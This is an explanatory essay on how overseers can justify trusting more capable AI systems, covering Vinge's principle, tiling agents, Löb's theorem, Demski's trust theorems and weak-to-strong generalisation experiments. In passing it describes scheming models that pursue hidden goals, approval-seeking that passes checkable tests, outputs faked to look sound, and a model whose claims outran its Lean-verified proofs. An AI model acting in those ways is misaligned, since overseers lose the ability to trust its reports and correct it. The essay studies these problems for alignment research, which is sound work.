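# Trusting More Capable AI Systems in Human Oversight and Automated Alignment Research

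## What does it mean to trust a system whose actions you cannot predict?

Trust in more capable AI systems is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm. The problem arises when an overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker AI system, has to judge a system that outperforms it. The overseer cannot predict everything the system will do, and often cannot tell whether the system's work is correct by inspecting it. The overseer still has to decide whether to run the system, use its work or give it the next task.

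Much of the early writing on this problem was about machines trusting other machines. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, asked how an AI system that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites its own code, could have good reason to expect the result to still pursue the original goal. AI developers now face a practical version of this problem, because they use human reviewers and weaker models to supervise stronger models and have started to assign AI safety research to AI models.

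### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never did. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics, reprints Vinge's account. To write down exactly what a far cleverer character would think of, an author would have to think of it too.

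Vinge's principle holds that an agent designing a more capable agent must usually approve the design without knowing the new agent's exact future actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated the principle in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) says they named it after Vinge because he had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

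The standard argument that you cannot fully predict a system more capable than you uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play that move yourself and be as good at chess as Deep Blue. So if you are worse at chess than Deep Blue, you must be unable to predict some of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who wants to write a superhuman chess program has to give up the ability to foresee its exact moves without a machine's help. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) similarly argues that if Deep Blue's programmers had been able to foresee every move, they would have built a program no better at chess than themselves.

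The argument shows only that a weak player cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves. The player will still guess many of them, such as obvious recaptures and forced replies, but in chess a few wrong guesses are enough to lose. The argument also requires a domain in which the predictor does not already know the best play, which is why the claim includes the word "usually". Anyone who has learned perfect noughts and crosses can tell which moves a superintelligence would consider, because no better moves exist.

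A reader's comment under the Arbital entry raises a better objection, that a patient person could predict every move exactly by running Deep Blue's program by hand. This is true in theory, and it shows that the principle applies only to predictors with limited time and computing power. The objection matters more for modern AI models than for chess, because developers can run a model on any input they like and read the output. But this reveals an action only by having the system produce it, one input at a time, and no developer can test every input a model will receive in use. Seeing the action also doesn't settle whether it was a good one, just as a beginner who watches Deep Blue push a pawn may have no idea what the move is for.

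### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a game tree. From the current position, it generated possible moves, then the replies to them, and so on for many steps. It scored the positions at the end of the search by how favourable they looked, worked the scores back to the current position, and played the move with the best score. Its programmers could not have predicted which move it would play against Kasparov, but they knew the rule it would use to choose. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes their resulting belief that Deep Blue was "trying to win" as justified but abstract. "Trying" here means that the code selected moves for their estimated contribution to winning.

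An overseer might know three different things about a system: the action it will take, the outcome its actions will lead to, and the process that picks the action. Deep Blue's programmers knew little about which moves it would make. They could be nearly certain of the outcome, a win, against an ordinary club player, but not against Kasparov. They knew a great deal about the process, since they had written it.

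It is possible to predict the outcome of a system's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, although people often assume otherwise. A thought experiment in Arbital shows how. Suppose a novice knows so little chess that, when Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, she gives each a probability of 5 percent. Her forecast is well calibrated, because over many such positions, the moves she rated at 5 percent will be played about 5 percent of the time. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to her probabilities. She has the same expectations about either player's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

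A surprising move is also evidence of opposite things depending on which program played it. When Deep Blue plays a move that a good amateur thought unlikely, it must have scored that move above every alternative, including the one the amateur considered best. The move probably has some merit he missed, and the game will go worse for him than he thought. When RandomBlue plays the same move, the most likely explanation is that it happened to draw a bad one, and he should expect to win sooner. Whether he should read the move as strong or as a blunder therefore depends on what he believes about how it was chosen. (A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need such beliefs, because it could trace every line of play and work out the outcome from the moves alone.) The overseer of a strong AI model who meets an unfamiliar step in a long argument is in much the same position as the amateur,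 except that he may not know which of the two players he is facing.

An overseer can often reasonably rely on a system's record of good outcomes without examining the process behind them, but the record can mislead. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit worked on the test bench, but it would presumably have produced nothing in a room without computers. Good results support trust only to the extent that the process behind them would keep producing good results in new conditions, and a test alone does not show whether it would.

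Impressive results also don't show what goal a system is pursuing. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that its builders were very intelligent, and even that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. An overseer can likewise be quite sure that a model is capable but unsure what it is using that capability for.

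### Vingean reflection and abstract trust

Vingean reflection is reasoning about what an agent will bring about when no one can predict its exact actions. The agent may be the reasoner's successor or the reasoner itself a little later. A chess player does this on a small scale when she decides to think for another minute. She takes the minute because she expects her further thoughts to aim at winning, even though she cannot know what they will be. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a longer study by Fallenstein and Soares, applies this to self-improving AI. Such a system has to reason abstractly about its smarter successors, and the study's formal model of this was an agent that proves things about its successors.

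How abstract the terms must be depends on the system. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial military general that runs a whole war. Existing methods of program verification might establish that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would have far more freedom and would devise strategies nobody had listed, so checking it against a list of permitted behaviours would miss most of what mattered. Whoever appointed it would need to know something about how it selects strategies.

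Abstract trust is justified confidence in a system, based on general facts about it rather than a prediction of each action. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without requiring that it be justified: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to do so. This definition is relative to a stated set of possible modifications and is useful for proving theorems, but a careless overseer who sees nothing to fix also satisfies it. Most people want to know when an overseer would be right to leave a system as it is. Demski and colleagues also ask this question, and they regard it as a version of the alignment problem when humans are deciding whether to trust an AI system.

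Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Researchers now use the word for weaker systems as well. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems aligned and how to tell whether they are.

Many of these researchers worry most about scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for a system that behaves well in training to gain power later. Under either definition, a system that isn't scheming can still do bad work, by cheating on a particular test or making honest mistakes. So even if an overseer has somehow ruled out scheming, that alone does not justify believing what the system produces.

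### Two situations people face

An overseer may have to accept or reject a stronger model's work, such as a proof, a large piece of code or an analysis of an experiment. During training, developers can also use these verdicts as the signal that shapes the model. If the overseer tends to favor confident prose, the model may learn to write confidently whether or not it is right.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let an overseer supervise systems that outperform it on a task, mostly by giving the overseer AI help. How far these methods can go is an open question. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online gig workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone divided the job into small parts and had AI systems debate the difficult points in front of them. He is more hopeful about overseeing work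 that is only about as good as that of the best human experts.

The other situation is delegating alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and are critical of the idea, describe a typical plan. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then help gather evidence about the next, more capable generation. If the evidence looks good enough, the developers deploy that generation and use it to vet the one after it. People do a smaller share of the research at each step, until the agents outperform them at every relevant task and take over the main responsibility for it.

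In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might design safer ones, if people could trust the research enough. They also thought it unsafe to delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers. Anthropic has since tried automated researchers on ten alignment failures, including models that give in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth.

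In both situations, as in the successor problem, there is no usable simulation of the more capable system. If a parent system could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would gain nothing from the successor's greater intelligence. Similarly, an overseer who could work out what a stronger model ought to conclude would not need the model.

They also share high stakes, which are clearest for delegated research. Carlsmith points out that when a flawed evaluation spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, the training run fails and the developers try again, but when it spoils the case for a powerful system's safety, they may not get another try. Bowkis and colleagues add that most sciences correct errors of judgement by iteration, but alignment has no safe way to do this because a mistake may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

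Some differences from the successor problem make it harder for a human overseer to justify trust, and others make it easier. In MIRI's version, an AI system reasons about a successor built much like itself. It could argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, though this argument turns out to have hidden pitfalls even there. A human overseer can rely much less on such similarity.

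Modern models are more troubling because they are trained. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the search procedure that chose its moves. The developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody has written down the rule that then picks the outputs. An overseer of a trained model therefore mostly lacks the knowledge that the chess example depended on. She has to infer the process from the model's behaviour, from its internal workings so far as anyone can read them, or from how the training went.

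People can inspect the products of research before acting on them. They can read the proof, rerun the experiment or ask a colleague to look for the flaw. They can't do this with a successor system that its parent has already set running. Carlsmith calls inspecting the work itself output-focused evaluation, and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at whoever or whatever produced the work. For example, a reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the claims or rely on the professors' reputation and the peer review, and most people do some of both.

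However, an overseer who inspects a model's work still has to ask about the process that produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is good evidence only because Bob probably could not invent a false story that held together so well. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, an employer who checks a programmer's code may catch every innocent bug but miss one that the programmer carefully hid. How much an overseer learns from reading a model's work therefore depends on what the model could have faked and whether it had any tendency to do so, and she cannot determine either from the work alone.

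Researchers have proposed several ways around this. An overseer might split a hard question into parts small enough to judge, let two AI systems argue against each other, or check the work with a procedure that would expose an error no matter who made it. She cannot directly support the belief that the work is right, so each proposal has her rely on a different belief that its proponents think she can support. For each proposal, we can ask what she must believe for it to work and what evidence she has for that belief.

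## How has trust in a smarter successor been made precise?

Early attempts to make this kind of trust precise used an imaginary agent that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action achieves the agent's goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", and Nate Soares wrote an easier guide to the paper, *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A property tiles if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from its later versions or successors, so the property repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether acting only on proofs could tile.

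Fallenstein and Soares, who reviewed this work for MIRI in 2015, thought it unlikely that real agents would base everything they do on formal proofs. They still considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, because the usual model of a rational agent does not respect Vinge's principle. The usual agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs. Textbook versions also assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it knows its successor's code and inputs, it already knows the outputs, so it doesn't need to trust the successor. A proof-based agent can prove general facts about a program without knowing what the program will output.

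### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent runs a power station, aims to keep it safe, and is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, but it can read the successor's code and see that the successor, too, will act only on proofs. It reasons that the successor will have proved any action safe before taking it, so any action the successor takes will be safe. No particular action appears in this argument. Arbital describes this as the form Vingean reflection takes in the theory of tiling agents, where the parent agent refers to the successor's observations, thoughts and actions only inside quantifiers (phrases such as "for every action").

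The trouble is the step from "the successor will have proved it safe" to "it will be safe". Call the axioms that both agents use T, and write Prov(φ) for the statement that T proves φ. For every claim φ of the form "this action keeps the station safe", the parent needs a proof of

Prov(φ) → φ

or "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Mathematicians who work with a system like T accept this without a second thought. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb found that T itself can prove very little of it. His theorem applies to any system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic:

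If T proves (Prov(φ) → φ), then T proves φ.

So the parent can prove "if provable, then true" about an action only when it can already prove that the action is safe, and then it doesn't need the successor's judgement. It can't do this for actions it hasn't thought of, which are the reason for building a smarter successor. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The parent can't avoid it by adding the axiom "whatever my axioms, including this one, prove is true". By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every claim, so a successor using it could prove any action safe, including switching off the cooling.

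Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's more famous result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can deduce that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, which means T proves φ.

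The obstacle also affects an agent that never builds a successor. Suppose that today it proves a long lemma in T, writes "proved" in its notes and deletes the proof to save memory. Tomorrow it will have excellent evidence that T proves the lemma, but it can't infer the lemma from this by reasoning in T, so it has to find the proof again.

A commenter on Soares's walkthrough thought that the parent only had to check that the successor would act solely on proofs in T and would put the same restriction on anything it built. The parent can check both, but knowing that every descendant will have proofs doesn't let it conclude that any descendant will be safe. A human designer already convinced that T proves no falsehoods could reasonably accept the arrangement, but the parent can't reach that conviction by its own rules. The restriction would also stop every later agent from improving its logic,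 a drawback raised in the same discussion.

### A chain of three agents

A parent can prove "if provable, then true" about a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. For example, agent C reasons in a system T0, which contains arithmetic and some facts about the power station. Agent B reasons in T1, which is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ" for every claim φ. Agent A reasons in T2, which is T1 plus the axiom "if T1 proves φ, then φ" for every claim φ.

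1. A considers building B. It knows that B will act only on a T1 proof that the action is safe, and A's extra axioms allow it to conclude that the action will be safe. A approves B without any idea of what B will do.
2. B decides to build C. It knows that C will act only on a T0 proof, and B's extra axioms cover T0. B approves C.
3. C would like to build D, a faster copy of itself that also reasons in T0. For this it needs "if T0 proves φ, then φ", which Löb's theorem puts out of reach. C can only approve a D whose axioms are weaker than T0.

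Each generation can prove less than the one before it. T1 proves that T0 is consistent, and by Gödel's result T0 can't prove this about itself. Starting with a stronger theory only delays the problem. An agent that begins with T100 can have a hundred generations of successors before one gets stuck where C did.

"Weaker" here refers to the axioms and not to speed or ingenuity. C may find proofs in an hour that A would never have found. Even so, A could accept some arguments that C has to reject, and the line ends with an agent that can't approve a copy of itself running on better hardware. (Trained models don't reason from fixed axioms, so whether trust runs down along a chain of them is a separate question.)

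Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Abram Demski, who has continued the work on tiling, now prefers a probabilistic approach. In a reply, apparently his own, under his *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he says he lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks proving safety properties of the system as a whole is a better aim than proving a safety condition for every action.

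### Trust with probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed an obstacle to agents trusting their successors, but Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent would do so.

A probabilistic agent can trust its successor without assuming that everything the successor concludes is true. If it learns that its successor gives a claim a probability of 90 percent, it can give the claim about 90 percent too. The match has to be approximate, because an agent that deferred exactly to its later self on every claim would contradict itself on sentences such as "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent learned that tomorrow's figure would be 40 percent, it should conclude that the sentence is certainly true, but exact deference would require it to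 give the sentence 40 percent.

Probabilistic agents also need a way to represent themselves. Researchers at MIRI found one in reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let a program look up the output of any program, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* explains why this doesn't help with Vinge's principle. An agent with such an oracle can foresee everything its successor will do, which makes trust easy, but no one knows how to build a computer that could do this.

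Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the look-ahead. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has worked them out. For example, a reasoner who hasn't computed a distant digit of π might give 10 percent to the claim that it is a 7. The method treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and simple trading programs look for patterns to exploit as prices change from day to day. A logical inductor is any process that sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

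Logical induction relaxes an older argument for obeying the laws of probability, that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that the older argument imagines a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the bettor's beliefs. A bookmaker who has done more computing can always take money from a real, limited reasoner, and this doesn't make the reasoner irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that a reasoner not be easy to exploit.

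Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later judgement. If you ask it today how likely a claim is, supposing that it will later give the claim a probability above p, its answer will be at least roughly p. This is because, if today's price in the market stayed predictably well below tomorrow's, a trader could profit forever by buying today and selling tomorrow. The result is consistent with Vinge's principle, since the reasoner trusts its later probability without having computed it.

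However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues note, and no one can say in general how long they take to become sensible. The guarantee also covers beliefs but not actions, so an agent could expect its later self to be well informed and still want to change what that self will do.

### Trust as leaving another agent alone

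Demski and colleagues define trust directly in terms of actions. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other. They apply this definition to "agent-moments", each of which is an agent at the moment of a single decision, so an agent on Monday can trust or distrust itself on Tuesday. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, where the possible modifications include ones that would break the properties.

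A good property usually does not tile on its own. For example, an agent might have a rule against deceiving its operators and a habit of checking its plans for deception. If it keeps the rule but deletes the habit to save time, the rule may soon stop having any effect. An argument that the rule tiles therefore has to cover everything the rule depends on, which in practice means studying the whole design.

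They list four pairings to which such theorems could apply:

- An AI system trusts another AI system, often its own later version. This bears on whether safety properties would survive self-modification.
- Any agent trusts any agent. This is a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends replacing itself with another one is in some sense inconsistent.
- A human trusts an AI system. If people built a system to a certain design, would they later have cause to wish it were otherwise?
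- An AI system trusts a human. An AI system that trusts people in this sense has no wish to interfere when they try to correct it or shut it down, a property that researchers call corrigibility.

They consider the human-to-AI case perhaps even more important than the AI-to-AI case, but their theorems are about a single agent and its own later decisions.

The agent in the theorems follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for self-trust. A being who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, and a policy of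 refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, and under most decision theories an agent would refuse. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewire itself to pay, which means it doesn't trust its later self. An updateless agent pays, so it has no reason to rewire itself.

UDT 1.1, one of Dai's two versions of UDT, chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. *Understanding Trust* proves (Theorem 1) that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that has already chosen all its responses has no later decisions to trust. It is also impossible to build a powerful agent this way.

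UDT 1.0 makes one choice at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, which is closer to the situation that Vinge's principle describes. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask the agent to press a red or green button, erase its memory of the choice, then tell it that this is the second time and ask again. It knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again and earn $5 at best. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself. Theorem 2 avoids the problem by making what the authors call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent never faces such situations. This amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

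### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Suppose the agent in the power station could solder its circuits tonight so that it will open valve 3 if the pressure alarm sounds tomorrow. The theorem requires five assumptions.

1. Limited self-modification. Each modification fixes the response to one observation and can't force any further modification.
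2. Fine-grained fairness. Soldering in the response is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then opening valve 3 by choice.
3. Faith in joint argmax. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) The agent can leave tomorrow's action to a calculation that finds the best combination of an action tonight and an action tomorrow. It values this at least as highly as the best combination it could name now.
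4. Action coordination. The agent is certain that the action which will look best tomorrow, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
5. Knowledge of the decision procedure. The agent is certain that tomorrow's action will be whatever the UDT 1.0 rule recommends, although it doesn't know which action that is.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof compares soldering the circuits tonight with leaving tomorrow's choice open. By fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then opening valve 3, which can't be worth more than the best combination of actions for tonight and tomorrow. By faith in joint argmax, naming that combination now is worth no more than leaving tomorrow's part of it to the calculation. By action coordination, the calculation gives the same result as tomorrow's own best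 choice. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will make that choice, so it gains nothing by forcing it. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action tonight that leaves the circuits alone.

The argument has nearly the same structure as the one from 2013. "Tomorrow's action will come from the UDT 1.0 rule" corresponds to "the successor will have proved it safe". Faith in joint argmax corresponds to "if provable, then true", since it lets the agent infer how good an action will be from how it will be chosen. In the proof-based model, Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving this step. In the probabilistic model nothing rules it out, but Demski and colleagues had to assume it.

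They admit that this assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent doesn't have to know its future action, but it must estimate how good the action will be as accurately as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Deep Blue's programmers knew much less, since they expected strong moves without knowing how strong each would be.

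The assumption rules out only estimates that are too low, so a recklessly overconfident agent, whose estimate is too high, satisfies it and will leave itself alone. Theorem 3 therefore gives a condition under which an agent will trust itself, but we need a further reason to think that this trust is justified.

The authors also say that the restrictions on self-modification are severe, though they expect later work to relax them a good deal. They add that the proof relies heavily on the agent having expectations about its own expectations. Ordinary probability theory handles these badly, and the known remedy takes more computing than any real agent could do. They present all their theorems as preliminary sketches.

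### Work since March 2025

One simplification in the theorems above is that self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work as intended. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, removes this simplification by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

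*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript with no sign of independent review, relaxes the assumption that almost violates Vinge's principle. Its theorems are best treated as claims. The agent may now underestimate the value of its future choice by up to some amount ε. This error doesn't grow over the course of the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. Later, the agent makes repeated decisions and learns from the results, and its average error over all the rounds so far shrinks to zero.

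This would be real progress if it holds up, because the agent no longer needs perfect knowledge of how good its choices will be. But the average error can shrink to zero while large errors continue forever, as long as they become rare enough. That might be acceptable for an agent that places small bets, but an agent that runs a power station may not survive the first large error.

Each version of the result also adds a condition or weakens the guarantee. In one, the agent's choices in different situations must be statistically independent. In another, the agent accepts the best outcome within a limited set of situations, which may not include the best one overall. A third guarantees the best outcome, but the agent must commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, at ever longer intervals. It can imitate the effects of an irreversible self-modification on its behaviour instead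 of making the modification, but it must still try every ordinary action, including any that would destroy the station. All the versions cover only an agent whose later self shares its system of beliefs. Trust in a successor with separate beliefs, which is the case that matters to an overseer of AI, remains an open problem.

Demski is now studying when one reasoner should trust another that has separate beliefs. On MATS's *Abram Demski* page, written for applicants to a research training programme, he describes a model in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and a second represents progress in AI.

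*What comes with cheap math* (2026), an essay evidently by Demski, describes the state of this project. He and Anson Berns took their criterion of trust from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper. Roughly, you trust an expert if, for any quantity, learning that her estimate is at least t would make your own estimate at least t. Someone who trusts an expert this way would rather let the expert choose for them than choose for themselves. This criterion fits an overseer better than the earlier definition because the overseer and the expert can start with different information. It also closely resembles the self-trust result for logical inductors, with an expert in place of the later self.

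His results are not yet firm. Anthropic's model Claude produced most of the mathematics, and he told it to verify everything with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. At the time of writing, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the exact theorem statements. He had already caught big gaps several times between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected there were more. He adds that Lean can't check whether a model of the world is a good one. The set-up also ignores self-fulfilling predictions, and it covers only whether the feedback given to an AI system points at the right goal, not whether the trained system pursues that goal.

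Progress may stay slow because few people work on the problem. In late 2024, Demski knew of no one else from the earlier tiling research who was still pursuing it, and he thought the theory was far from producing advice for developers that wasn't already obvious.

### Could a human overseer meet the assumptions?

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but it doesn't stop people from trusting AI systems. A person can come to believe from evidence, without a proof, that a model reasons soundly, just as she believes that a calculator is accurate. Theorem 3 is more useful to her when she is deciding whether to override a trained network or leave it alone, because it lists what would have to be true for its argument to work.

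Limited self-modification does not describe what developers do, because further training adjusts numbers that affect a network's behaviour on many inputs at once. Correcting one bad answer may therefore change others that the developers never look at. Fine-grained fairness might hold roughly for narrow interventions, such as adding a filter that replaces one dangerous answer with a refusal. Users then get much the same result as if the model had refused by itself. Fine-grained fairness still fails if other people care how the refusal came about, as a regulator might.

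Trusting joint argmax would require a good estimate of how valuable the network's choices will be. A track record can provide that estimate for familiar tasks that people know how to score, but it is much weaker evidence when the task is of a new kind or nobody can tell good work from bad.

Besides the listed conditions, the theorem's set-up assumes that the agent tonight and the agent tomorrow have the same utility function and the same prior probabilities. A human overseer can't assume that a model shares her goals, because that is much of what she is trying to find out. The shared prior is also a problem. Demski writes in *Coherent Care* (2026) that a prior seems like a lot to assume when modelling trust between humans and AI systems, since the two may not describe the world in the same concepts. An overseer can hardly share a model's prior probabilities for claims she can't express.

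The assumption that a human overseer most clearly fails to meet is knowing the successor's decision procedure. The updateless agent doesn't know what it will do tomorrow, but it knows the rule it will follow, because the rule is its own. An overseer who knows how developers scored a network in training still doesn't know which rule the network follows, because many different rules could earn the same scores and then behave differently on new inputs.

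A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that researchers could avoid this difficulty by leaving the algorithm unknown and looking for good informal arguments about what the system would converge to as it learned. Someone, again apparently Demski, replied that an unknown algorithm might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement, and that no one knows how to rule this out. He added that what a system converges to is a poor guide because interesting learning systems would take too long to get there. The reader answered that good enough arguments would have to show that any inner agents were contained, but he doubted that people could learn to set up such training within two decades.

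Some proposals try to make up for the missing rule by giving the overseer other advantages. Christiano's universality, for example, is the condition that the overseeing process is better informed than the system it oversees. Without such an advantage, the overseer has only indirect evidence of how the network chooses. That evidence might make her fairly confident, but Theorem 3 assumes that the agent is certain.

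## What evidence about a trained model could justify trust in work no one can check?

Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, the overseer of a trained model doesn't know the procedure that picks its outputs. Suppose the model gives her a long argument that the next generation of AI systems will be safe, and nobody can tell whether the argument is sound. She can see that it is clear, detailed and free of obvious mistakes. As with Bob's alibi, these features count in its favour only if the model would have trouble faking them. In Carlsmith's terms, output-focused evaluation can't settle the question, so any trust in the argument must rest on process-focused evaluation.

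People use process evidence about each other all the time. Carlsmith points out that a researcher often has good reason to believe a colleague is mostly trying to do good work. An overseer may find it harder to get such evidence about a model.

He treats process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalisation. We know something about how a model behaves when people can judge its work, and we want to know how it will behave when they can't. An overseer can look for evidence in the model's behaviour on checkable tasks, its internal workings and its written reasoning.

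### Good behaviour on checkable tasks

Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Carlsmith suggests training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If its skill carries over, that is some evidence that it would also carry over to level 3. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the step from level 2 to 3 resembles the step from level 1 to 2. The two steps always differ in one way, because graders can spot mistakes at level 2 but not at level 3.

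This difference matters because a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. No test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed this. Similarly, on checkable tasks, the correct answer is nearly always the one that graders approve of. A model that had learned to seek approval would pass tests on these tasks, but on an uncheckable task it would give whichever answer looked best.

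In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the related question of whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. They used a small model in place of the human overseer.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on these flawed labels.
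3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

If the student does better than its supervisor, this is weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues hoped for it because a large model may already have learned what it needs for the task, so that the labels only have to show it which task to do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

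PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

For example, suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20, or 0.75. A student that did no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model, which learned from correct answers, would score 1. A high PGR doesn't mean the work is reliable. The student in this example is still wrong a quarter of the time, and even with a PGR of 1 it would be wrong a fifth of the time.

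Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of two-choice language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but could recover over 40 percent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This last result is the most troubling for an overseer, because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well.

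Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, going up in small steps helped, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one. Neither method worked on every task. AI agents have since tried to improve on such methods.

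The confidence method works by letting the student overrule its supervisor, which helps only when the student is right. The experimenters had the correct answers, so they could tell that it usually was. An overseer of uncheckable work doesn't have them, so she can't calculate the student's accuracy or the ceiling. She would have to use a PGR measured on some other task, and the results above range from almost nothing to nearly 80 percent.

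Without correct answers, it is also hard to know when to stop training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise, then fall as the student began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

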